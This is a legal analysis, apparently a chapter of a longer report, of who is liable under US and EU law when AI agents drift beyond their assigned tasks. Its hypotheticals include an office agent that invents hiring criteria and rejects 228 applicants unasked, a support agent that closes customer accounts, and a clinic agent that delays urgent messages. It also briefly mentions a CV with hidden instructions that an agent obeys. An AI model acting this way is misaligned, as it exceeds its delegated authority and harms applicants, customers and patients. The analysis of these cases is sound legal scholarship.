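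The Commission had not published its final classification guidelines by early December 2026, so paragraph 12 could change. The guidelines will not be binding, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* advises that a provider who departs from the Commission's reading will need to document its reasons.

The European Commission has also promised separate guidelines on Article 25 that explain in more detail when a deployer becomes a provider. Those had not appeared either. They are the obvious place for the Commission to say whether an agent's own behaviour can change its purpose, but it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Uuk reports that when the Act's new Advisory Forum met on 16 November, AI agents were still only a possible topic for its future work.

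## American laws on automated decisions and discrimination

If the employer is in Denver, what the provider wrote about hiring matters less at first, because the American laws that fit the jobs inbox mostly depend on what a system did to someone. This helps a refused applicant, since the agent chose among 240 people whether or not anybody meant it to. Intention matters later, in the rules on what the provider must disclose and whether it shares liability. The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions, so the relevant law consists of two states' new rules and decades-old federal laws on employment and credit reporting.

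### What Colorado's law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. It defines "automated decision-making technology" as technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a ranking, that is used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The technology becomes "covered" when someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Neither definition refers to what the provider intended.

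Colorado's concept of material influence is similar to the EU's, but it has two conditions. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the field. Clerical uses don't count. The office agent cut 240 applicants to 12, which easily meets both conditions.

The employer might try to rely on one of the exclusions. The law excludes calculators, spam filters and any tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, draft or route information for human review, but the office agent did more than organise files for a person to read. The law also excludes routine scheduling and workflow management, which is how the manager would have described Friday's task, but scheduling is exempt only if it doesn't materially influence who gets selected.

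Another exclusion, which could matter more, covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to give them information, answer questions or generate other content. It applies if nobody contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for consequential decisions, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in them. The exclusion seems meant for chatbots, but the provider of an office agent could argue that writing to applicants is communication too. If that were right, an agent that started making hiring decisions would fall outside the law because no one had intended it to make them. The argument looks weak, since choosing whom to interview isn't a way of giving applicants information. And if the employer connected the agent to the jobs mailbox and told it to fill interview slots, it would be hard to argue that nobody had configured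 it for hiring.

### Deadlines the employer doesn't know about

A deployer must notify people before using a covered system on them, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to explain in plain language the decision, the system's part in it, and how to find out more. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system and must look at the underlying evidence.

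In the jobs case, the employer fails to give notice on Friday afternoon. It may well miss the deadline for the explanations too, because the thirty days run from the decision, not from the day someone at the firm learns of it. If the manager discovers the refusals in the sixth week, the explanations are already late for all 228 people.

The employer can argue from the statute's wording that the duties don't apply. They cover a deployer that "uses" a system "to materially influence" a decision, which in ordinary English implies intent, and this employer used the agent to book interviews. But the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a first draft that the attorney general's office filed in August, defined "deploy" as making use of a covered system "in a way that" materially influences a consequential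 decision. Under that definition, the employer's intent is irrelevant. The office later revised the draft, but the definition at least shows how the enforcer read the statute.

The August draft would also have required more than a reference to "internal standards or policies" as an explanation. A deployer that couldn't explain how the system had influenced the decision would be in breach. If the system had drawn inferences about someone, the deployer would have to identify those inferences and the data behind them. One of the draft's examples is a job applicant rejected because of what a system inferred from employment history and location, which is close to the office agent's case, where career gaps and long commutes counted against applicants. The employer could give the carer that explanation only if the agent had kept a record of its criteria.

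### How drift lets the provider out

The Colorado law also requires developers to give deployers a statement of intended uses and known harmful uses, a description of known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. This duty applies only if somebody marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system to influence consequential decisions. A provider that sold an office agent for mail and calendars, and never offered it for hiring, would owe the employer none of these documents.

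The same limit applies when a refused applicant sues for discrimination under state law. The court divides liability between developer and deployer by relative fault, but the developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system as the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The provider's liability therefore shrinks as the agent strays from its described job. This makes sense when a customer deliberately misuses a product, but much less sense when the agent drifts, because the provider may have built in the tendency to guess that caused the problem.

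An applicant could argue that a provider that advertised its agent for any office job also advertised it for hiring, although the statute has no counterpart to paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, which would presume this. The word "configured" may help the applicant more. If the provider shipped the agent with permission to send mail unasked and set it to fill gaps in its instructions by default, the agent behaved on Friday just as its provider had configured it to. No court has yet considered whether "configured" covers such settings.

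If a court finds the provider 40% at fault but also finds that the provider had not intended or configured the use, the provider pays nothing. The law does not create joint and several liability, under which one defendant can have to pay the whole sum, so it is unclear whether the employer owes the applicant 60% of her loss or all of it. The provider's contract can add to the employer's liability. Colorado normally voids contract terms that shift liability for a firm's own discriminatory acts onto the other party, but it makes an exception for a developer if the customer used its product in an unintended way and the developer met its disclosure duties.

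In Europe, a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose can take on the provider's obligations. Colorado's statute requires a modification to be a "deliberate change", so unintended drift can't turn an employer into a developer. The employer is still a deployer, however, and the statute expressly bars it from using automated technology as an excuse for breaking other laws.

### The attorney general's rules

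The legislature left it to the attorney general to clarify what "materially influence" means. According to Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm, the attorney general's office also asked for views on how to divide responsibility when a deployer relies on an outside vendor's tool. The office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

The October draft would have presumed material influence whenever the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the individual and that output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if a trained recruiter independently reached the same view as the software, and it would therefore apply more often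 to more accurate tools. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to comply, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also pressed for more time at the hearing.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay made the opposite complaint, arguing that deployers could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility.

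Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But a presumption only settles who has to bring the evidence. A rejected applicant has no way to show what a recruiter was thinking, while the employer can at least ask the recruiter.

Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, though they were not yet final in early December. The rules keep a presumption that covers any rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person that the deployer reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". An employer can rebut it by showing that the person deciding had the time, authority and expertise for an independent review and looked at substantial other information. The employer cannot rebut it if a manager hired the top name on a ranked list without reading anything else.

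This presumption is meant for cases where a human relies on a machine's output, and in the original jobs case no human saw the ranking. The presumption therefore doesn't apply, and the applicant has to rely on the statutory definition. Her case should meet it, because an output that determines the whole decision plainly affects the outcome. The presumption matters more if the agent gives the manager a list of 12 names. The manager might rebut it for the people they interviewed but could hardly do so for the 228 whose files they never opened.

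The adopted rules also give an employer 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete it, and AI "may not assist" in the review. If half of the refused applicants asked for review, someone would have to read 114 applications without AI, unless the employer could show that this was not commercially reasonable.

### Who can enforce it, and when

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice, explanation and review duties. If a violation seems curable, the office must first give the firm sixty days to fix it, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. If the agent cleared the inbox on a single Friday and nobody noticed, the employer would probably get the sixty days. But an agent that clears the inbox every week can produce repeated violations before anyone knows of the first. Crenshaw asked the attorney general to limit "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected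 failures, which would help such an employer only until it could reasonably be expected to check.

Drift is unlikely to be an early priority, because it is unintentional by definition and the letter that accompanied the October draft included a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) recounts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the predecessor law in April. A court order now bars the attorney general from enforcing the current law against anyone until two weeks after the judge rules. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights in place, so an applicant who suspects discrimination can still bring a claim.

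### California's narrower test

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which are those that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size threshold and includes non-profits.

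The technology must also "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. Colorado's law will therefore cover many tools that assist recruiters but that California's law does not cover.

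An unnoticed agent meets the narrower test more easily than a carefully supervised one. Nobody interpreted or analysed the office agent's ranking, or could have changed it, before the refusals went out, so a large enough employer in California would have made a significant decision without human involvement. The employer would not have given applicants the required notice when it collected their details, and it could not have described how the system worked or what would happen if they opted out.

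Businesses must normally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. A business is exempt in hiring if it uses the system solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer would struggle to qualify, because commute length isn't a measure of ability and nobody tested whether the agent's criteria worked. Perhaps the best argument available to an employer is that notice is due only for processing it plans to do, and that it planned none. That argument concerns only the notice, so the applicant would still have a right to an explanation or an appeal.

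### Discrimination without intent

An employer can break federal employment law without meaning to. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to the work. The Supreme Court held them unlawful regardless of the company's intent. Lawyers call this doctrine disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

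To make a claim, the applicant must first identify a particular employment practice and show that it disproportionately excludes a protected group, such as women. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

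Suppose that 120 of the 240 applicants were women and 120 were men, and that the agent's rule about career gaps left 3 women and 9 men among the 12 invited. The selection rates are 2.5% for women and 7.5% for men. Under the federal agencies' four-fifths guideline, a group's rate should normally be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, but the women's rate is only 33% of the men's. With only 12 places, though, random selection would produce a gap at least this large, in favour of either sex, about one time in seven. One Friday's result is therefore weak evidence, but the same pattern over a year of Fridays would be strong evidence if someone kept the records.

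The employer cannot defend itself at any of these steps by saying that nobody there chose the criteria, and because nobody chose them, they are also harder to justify. A firm that designed a test can usually say why it thought the test was relevant, but this employer would have to justify, after the fact, a preference for unbroken careers that the agent had picked up from a job advertisement and its training.

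The employer's better argument is that if the agent makes up new criteria each week, there is no stable rule, and so no "practice", for the applicant to challenge. She could answer that the practice was letting the agent handle the jobs mailbox, and that she can't separate the agent's criteria if they keep changing. Title VII allows a claimant to treat a decision-making process as a single practice when its elements can't be separated, and that seems to apply here.

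In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact liability, so applicants can expect less help from them than a few years ago. But the order cannot repeal a statute, and individuals can still sue under Title VII.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software is a private suit against Workday, whose recommendation tools employers use to process applications. Derek Mobley alleges that the tools disadvantaged people by race, age and disability. Workday never considered hiring Mobley itself, so he argues that it is liable as the "agent" of the employers that did (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the claims.

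The court reasoned that rejecting some candidates and advancing others is traditionally the employer's job, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated it to Workday's software. It distinguished this delegation from the use of software that mechanically applies criteria the employer has set, where the employer decides and the vendor only supplies a tool.

Under that distinction, the office agent looks even more like a legal agent than Workday's product does, because it wrote its own criteria. But the manager had delegated only the calendar. The office agent's provider could fairly argue that Workday sold its product to employers for handling applications, whereas its own customer never entrusted the software with any part of hiring. The applicant would reply that the software performed a hiring function anyway. *Mobley* doesn't settle this, and the general rules on when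 one party acts for another are a separate matter.

In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a collective action. It found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy, the use of Workday's system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Mobley had proposed a group of everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Certification at this stage requires little proof and does not decide whether the tools discriminated.

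Progress since then has been slow. Bussing read the order of 6 March 2026 after seeing excited accounts of it, and concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that it had changed very little. Law360 reported that in June the judge was sceptical of Workday's "odd" contention that California's civil rights laws don't apply to it, even though the company is based there.

A collective action like the one against Workday would be harder to bring when agents drift into making decisions nobody assigned to them. The Workday applicants have something in common because the company's customers used the same vendor's system for one purpose. People turned away by different office agents, each using different criteria, would have trouble pointing to a unified policy. Most of them would also not know that they belonged to a group.

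### When a score is a consumer report

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, the proposed class action over secret applicant scores, rely instead on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs files that outside agencies compile on people for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy, and she can dispute errors with the agency. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, so applicants should have had these protections.

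The theory is attractive because it doesn't require proof of discrimination. An applicant who never saw her score has a complaint even if the score was fair. The theory is also compatible with Colorado's law. In an example from the August draft rules, an employer uses a covered system that draws on a consumer report to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The federal notices it sends to the other 77 could also serve as the Colorado explanation if they included the state's extra information.

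The Fair Credit Reporting Act would do little for the people who applied through the jobs inbox. A consumer reporting agency is a business that gathers or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others. The office agent's provider had no such purpose, and the agent worked for the employer on CVs that applicants had sent to the employer themselves. That would change if the agent had bought background reports on the leading candidates. The employer would then have obtained consumer reports without making the required disclosure or getting the candidates' permission, and the manager would not know about that either.

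### Who answers for the refusals

The table shows how each law applies to the original jobs case if the Colorado and California rules are in force and the provider neither offered nor configured the agent for hiring.

| Law | What brings the refusals within it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's notice, explanation and review duties | The agent's output settled who got an interview | The employer, to the attorney general |
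| Colorado discrimination claims | The refusal breached state discrimination law | The employer; the provider escapes |
| California's automated-decision rules | No human took part, and the business is large enough | The employer |
| Title VII disparate impact | The criteria excluded a protected group without a job-related need | The employer; the provider only if a court extends *Mobley* |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Nothing, unless the agent obtained an outside report | Nobody on these facts |

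These laws mostly don't cover the retailer's customers. Ordinary shop accounts are not among Colorado's seven areas or on California's shorter list, and Colorado also excludes various activities related to fraud prevention. A customer might still have a claim if closing the account also ended an instalment plan, because the August draft counted instalment plans as a financial or lending service.

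Both lists include health care, but the clinic's patients get limited protection from this. Colorado exempts most providers that are subject to the federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, from the notice, explanation and review duties, except in decisions about employment. These providers need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. California's rules cover the "provision or denial" of health care. A clinic would argue that leaving a message until Monday neither provides nor denies care, though for a patient with chest pain the delay could amount to a denial.

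## Whether a business is bound by what its agent did

These American laws mostly place responsibility on the employer, but they rest on the assumption that the software's actions count as the employer's, which an employer may dispute. If a temp had refused 228 applicants without asking anyone, the firm could argue that the temp had no authority to do it, and it might try the same argument about its office agent. The rules for such arguments come from the law of agency, which is far older than software and in which "agent" has a different meaning.

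### Agents in law and agents in software

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control, as a lawyer does when settling a case for a client. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which excerpts a summary of American case law that courts often follow, requires both agent and principal to consent. Section 1.04 confines both roles to persons, and its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program goes wrong in a way nobody anticipated, the legal consequences are the same as for any other faulty instrument. Kleinberger (2011), who wrote a textbook on the subject, adds that a program cannot be an agent even when it serves as a go-between. *Mobley v. Workday* fits the rule because the alleged agent was the vendor, a company, which counts as a person in law.

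On this view the refusals are the employer's own emails, as if the manager had sent them with a mail-merge tool. That stops the employer from blaming the software, but it can also weaken an applicant's claim. An employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully, whereas the user of a tool is generally liable only for its own carelessness. Someone harmed by an office agent could therefore have a weaker claim than someone harmed by a temp who did the same thing.

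This is partly why lawyers keep drawing on the rules about human agents. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent authorised the agent's actions.

### What the firm authorised

An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that this authority extends to whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives.

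*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The assistant probably has implied authority to do so, because the boss stressed the urgency and said nothing about price. The paper also cites *Castillo v. Case Farms* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

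If the manager had given the same instruction to a human temp, the temp would have had to choose among the applicants and could reasonably have believed that the manager wanted a sensible choice. The refusals are harder to defend, because they weren't needed to fill the slots and most people know that a rejection is awkward to take back. Kolt points out that agents sometimes have a duty to seek clarification, and this looks like such a case. So the temp would probably have had authority for the 12 invitations but not for the 228 refusals, although the temp could argue that the word "clear" covered the refusals too.

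The retailer's position is weaker, because an employee with the support agent's target and powers would naturally conclude that closing accounts was one way to cut refund losses. Any authority the clinic's agent had came from practice. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that implied authority might arise where a user has repeatedly let an AI agent do a kind of task without intervening, as the clinic's staff did when they watched the "next week" folder fill up for months. That authority would cover delaying form requests, but not a message about chest pain, because no sensible receptionist would believe the clinic wanted it to wait.

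Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes, as long as the belief comes from something the principal said or did, whatever the principal privately wanted. A refusal sent from the firm's own address, in reply to an application the firm had invited, would easily pass this test. But the doctrine mainly protects people who want the agent's act to stand. It would help one of the 12 if the agent had promised to pay her train fare and the firm then declined to pay. The other 228 would want their refusals to have no effect, and the retailer's customers would want the same for the agent's closure of their accounts. The carer could argue that her application was still open, though the firm might respond by refusing her again. Apparent authority would be more useful to a patient who had believed the clinic's agent when it replied that her symptoms could safely wait.

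A business can be bound after the fact if it ratifies what its agent did. The American Law Institute defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which then takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. The business must know the important facts, so a manager who sees only a full calendar on Monday has not ratified the refusals. If an applicant complains and the firm reads the log and stands by the result, it has ratified them. So has a retailer that reviews the list of closed accounts and keeps the savings, or a clinic that learns how its folder fills up and lets the arrangement continue. A principal can't ratify only the parts of a single transaction it likes, so an employer that knowingly goes ahead with the 12 interviews may struggle to disown the refusals that came out of the same ranking.

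Ratification faces a technical obstacle, though. The American Law Institute reports a case about an unlawful advertising text in which a federal appeals court held that companies could not ratify an act by someone who had not been acting as their agent. Read strictly, this would prevent a business from ratifying anything its software did, since software is never an agent in the legal sense. The obstacle matters less if the law already treats the emails as the firm's own.

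### Detours and frolics

An employer is also liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employee acted without authority. These can include acts the employer had forbidden.

The old test comes from *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English case about a pedestrian knocked down by a horse and cart. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the driver had made a detour while on the master's business, but not if he had gone off on "a frolic of his own". The Restatement's modern version covers assigned work and conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

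All three cases look like detours, because each agent was still pursuing the task it had been given. A frolic would be something like using the firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The CV with hidden instructions is harder to classify, because an agent that obeys them serves the applicant's purpose while appearing to do the employer's work.

In 2000, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote that a computer would never go on a frolic of its own except in science fiction. Kolt quotes her and notes that the remark predates recent agents by decades.

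### Whether a broad goal covers the drift

An applicant's lawyer could argue from these rules that the employer is bound. The argument would be that the manager gave the office agent a broad goal, which carried broad implied authority. Screening the applicants served that goal, so it fell within the agent's authority even though nobody assigned it.

The Restatement offers some support. As Desai and Riedl explain, a principal who grants wide discretion may regret it later but is still bound by what the agent reasonably did. However, the manager's instruction was vague rather than broad. "See whoever you think best" would let the agent choose the interviewees, while "fill next week's interview slots" leaves it unclear whether the manager had thought about that choice at all.

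The argument also treats two separate tests as one. Authority depends on a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, but scope of employment does not. A temp who ignored an order not to write to applicants could still be acting within the scope of employment if they were trying to get the manager's job done. So the argument is doubtful as a claim about authority but much stronger as a claim about scope of employment.

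The most serious objection is that the test depends on what the employee intended, and software may have no intentions in law. The employer could argue that an agent without intentions cannot intend to serve the employer, so any independent conduct falls outside the scope. The applicant could argue that the exclusion is for employees with ends of their own, and that software has none, so it can never leave the scope. The wording slightly favours the employer. But it would be odd if the firm were liable for a temp who pursued its goals clumsily and not for software that did the same, as the employer's reading implies.

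Another objection is that the employer may have no wrong to answer for. Employers are vicariously liable for torts that their employees commit, but a program owes nobody a duty and so commits no tort. Diamantis (2021) says more generally in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that liability requires an injurious act, and that in law only people act. Turning someone down for a job also isn't normally a tort, whether a person or a program does it. An applicant who won completely on scope would still need discrimination law or some other rule that makes the refusal unlawful.

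Kolt quotes an earlier writer's warning that under agency law, the more autonomous an agent is, the less likely its principal is to be liable for its torts. Applied to software, this would reward an employer for supervising its office agent as little as possible.

### How far scholars take the comparison

Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Third Restatement, rejects the comparison as a matter of doctrine. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, quotes her view that an agentic AI system "lacks capacity to be an 'agent'" at common law. In 2006 she compared such software to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt thinks descriptions like these are out of date because AI systems can now deceive people and withhold information, which makes the old duties of honesty and disclosure relevant to them.

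A firm may still be liable even if its AI system isn't considered a legal agent. Better Markets argues that a company becomes liable once it gives an AI system authority to act and a customer who relies on that authority is harmed. This argument applies better to customers than to applicants, who usually haven't relied on anything.

Diamantis's later article, *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee if the company substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The employer in the jobs case meets both conditions, since it can restrict the agent or switch it off, and the agent saves a recruiter's time. This test avoids the question of what the software intended. The result is less clear when the provider also has substantial control and profits from every subscription.

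Kolt uses agency law to identify problems and does not propose applying it directly to AI. To divide liability among firms, Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The provider could then share liability, because it could have made approval the default for outgoing mail. Kolt finds the Restatement more useful for deciding when liability should arise, because it covers careless selection and supervision as well as authority and ratification. But it limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

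Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in a 2024 essay that Kolt cites, accept that AI systems have no intentions and argue that the law can ascribe intentions to them or judge them by objective standards. They add that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. Their approach seems the most promising answer to the objection about intention. A court could ask whether the employer would have been liable if a temp had sent the office agent's refusals, without having to decide what the agent meant by them.

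The reason for making principals answer for their agents also supports this. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* argues that the law lets people act through agents but holds them to the consequences of that choice. An employer that uses software to do a temp's work has made much the same choice. However, Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) treats "autonomous drift" as separate from ordinary tool use, because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

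### Contracts that software makes

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 addressed part of this problem for contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records without a person reviewing it at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

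The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, provides more explicitly that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. Its official commentary, published in 1999, calls such an agent a tool of the person who uses it. The commentary also anticipates programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and leaves courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to them.

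If the office agent had emailed someone an unconditional job offer, the employer could not disown it merely because no human wrote it. The retailer likewise could not treat a refund agreement as void merely because its support agent made it. But E-SIGN's attribution condition still depends on whether the agent had authority, and a refusal does not form a contract, so the two statutes do little to help the 228 applicants.

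### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada refused because a page on its website, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

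Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a description that later accounts often attribute to the airline. It rejected the argument, holding that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on what it said. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

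The decision treats software as an instrument and does not rely on vicarious liability. Its value as a precedent is limited because it is a Canadian small-claims decision about what a chatbot said, and it is especially limited for an agent that acts. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires reliance on a false statement. Most refused applicants could not show such reliance. An applicant might be able to if the office agent had written that the job was already filled and she had then accepted worse work elsewhere. The patient whom the clinic's agent had wrongly reassured might also be able to show it.

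### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, if a plaintiff claims that AI caused harm, a defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not assert as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Governor Gavin Newsom signed this rule into law as AB 316 in October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026 as California Civil Code section 1714.46. It applies to the provider of an office agent as well as to the employer.

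In *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses said it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but opposed it because they feared courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence relevant to causation. Legislators amended the bill in September to clarify which defences and evidence it still allowed.

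The final text still lets a defendant present evidence on causation and foreseeability and raise other defences. In the jobs case, the employer could not argue that the agent refused the carer by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have expected a scheduling instruction to produce refusals. Both arguments rest on the same facts, so a court will presumably have to ask whether the employer is using them to prove that the agent and not the firm was responsible, or that a careful firm would not have foreseen the refusals. The employer could also try to show that the carer would not have reached the last 12 under any fair procedure.

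Defendants may also point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity." The employer and the provider can therefore each blame the other, but presumably neither can assign a share of the fault to the agent, which is not legally a person or an entity. AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create a new claim, so an applicant must still show that some other law makes the employer or provider liable.

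### Making the AI itself a legal person

Much of this difficulty would disappear if the AI agent were a legal person. It could then be an agent in the legal sense, owe duties, and commit wrongs for which an employer might be liable. A legal person does not have to be human, since companies are legal persons too.

Arbel (2026) and co-authors develop a version of this idea called the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI systems run. It would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owner would connect the AI's actions to someone the law can identify. The AI systems in charge would need the company's resources to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and to avoid conduct that led to costly lawsuits. An applicant would benefit because the A-corp would have its own money and could be liable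 without proof that a manager or engineer had been careless.

One objection to holding an agent itself liable is that, as Frankfurt Kurnit points out, AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court. Giving an agent its own company would solve this only if someone put enough money into the company, and an employer that wanted to limit its risk would have a strong reason not to. The California Senate briefing quotes a similar warning that people and companies that profit from AI might avoid liability for the harm it does. Liability also seems unlikely to deter an office agent, which runs for an afternoon and owns nothing it could lose.

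Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Roman corporate bodies, Islamic endowments, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without such an officeholder, and making the agent a legal person would not provide one. A court can also hold a firm accountable without treating its AI agent as a legal person, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

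Rajagopalan's objection is persuasive in all three cases because each already involves an organisation with an address, staff and money. The refused applicant, for example, can pursue the employer, but if the office agent became a legal person, the employer could blame the agent. Personhood might be more useful for an agent with no identifiable owner, although someone would still have to provide the money to compensate its victims.

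## Negligence and product liability

An applicant who can't prove discrimination could try tort law, which covers careless harm. A tort claim doesn't depend on whether anyone had assigned the decision to the agent. But tort law protects people's bodies and property much better than their prospects, so it will probably help the clinic's patients far more than the 228 applicants.

### Suing the clinic or the employer

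In an American negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) divides causation into two elements. The first is that the injury would not have happened without the breach. The second, proximate cause, is that the breach was connected closely enough to the injury for liability to be fair.

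Abungu opens with a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Similarly, the clinic's mail agent might move a patient's Friday afternoon message about chest pain to the "next week" folder, and she might have a heart attack on Sunday. The clinic owes its patients a duty of care. To decide whether it breached that duty, a jury would ask whether a reasonable clinic would have let software postpone patients' messages without a rule for urgent symptoms or a person checking the folder.

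Causation is harder to prove. The patient must show that someone would otherwise have seen the message in time, and that prompt treatment would have helped. If the receptionist had already gone home and nobody reads the mailbox at weekends, the message would have waited until Monday anyway. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that courts already deal with this kind of uncertainty in medical malpractice cases. Some American courts compensate a patient for the lost chance of recovery, so someone who lost a 40% chance receives 40% of the full damages.

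The refused applicant's claim will probably fail at the first step. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* explains that negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant's person or property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a client's accounts, and a lender who had relied on them lost money. The lender could not recover it from the accountants for negligence. Courts make exceptions where the parties have a special relationship, such as a contract. The applicant could argue that the employer created one by inviting her to apply, but she would be asking the court to extend the exception.

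She would also have trouble proving causation. Even a fair procedure would have given only 12 of the 240 people an interview and one of them the job, so she can't easily prove that she would have been hired, and American courts generally award damages for a lost chance only in medical cases. The retailer's customers have suffered financial losses too, and would do better to rely on their contracts.

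### Suing the developer

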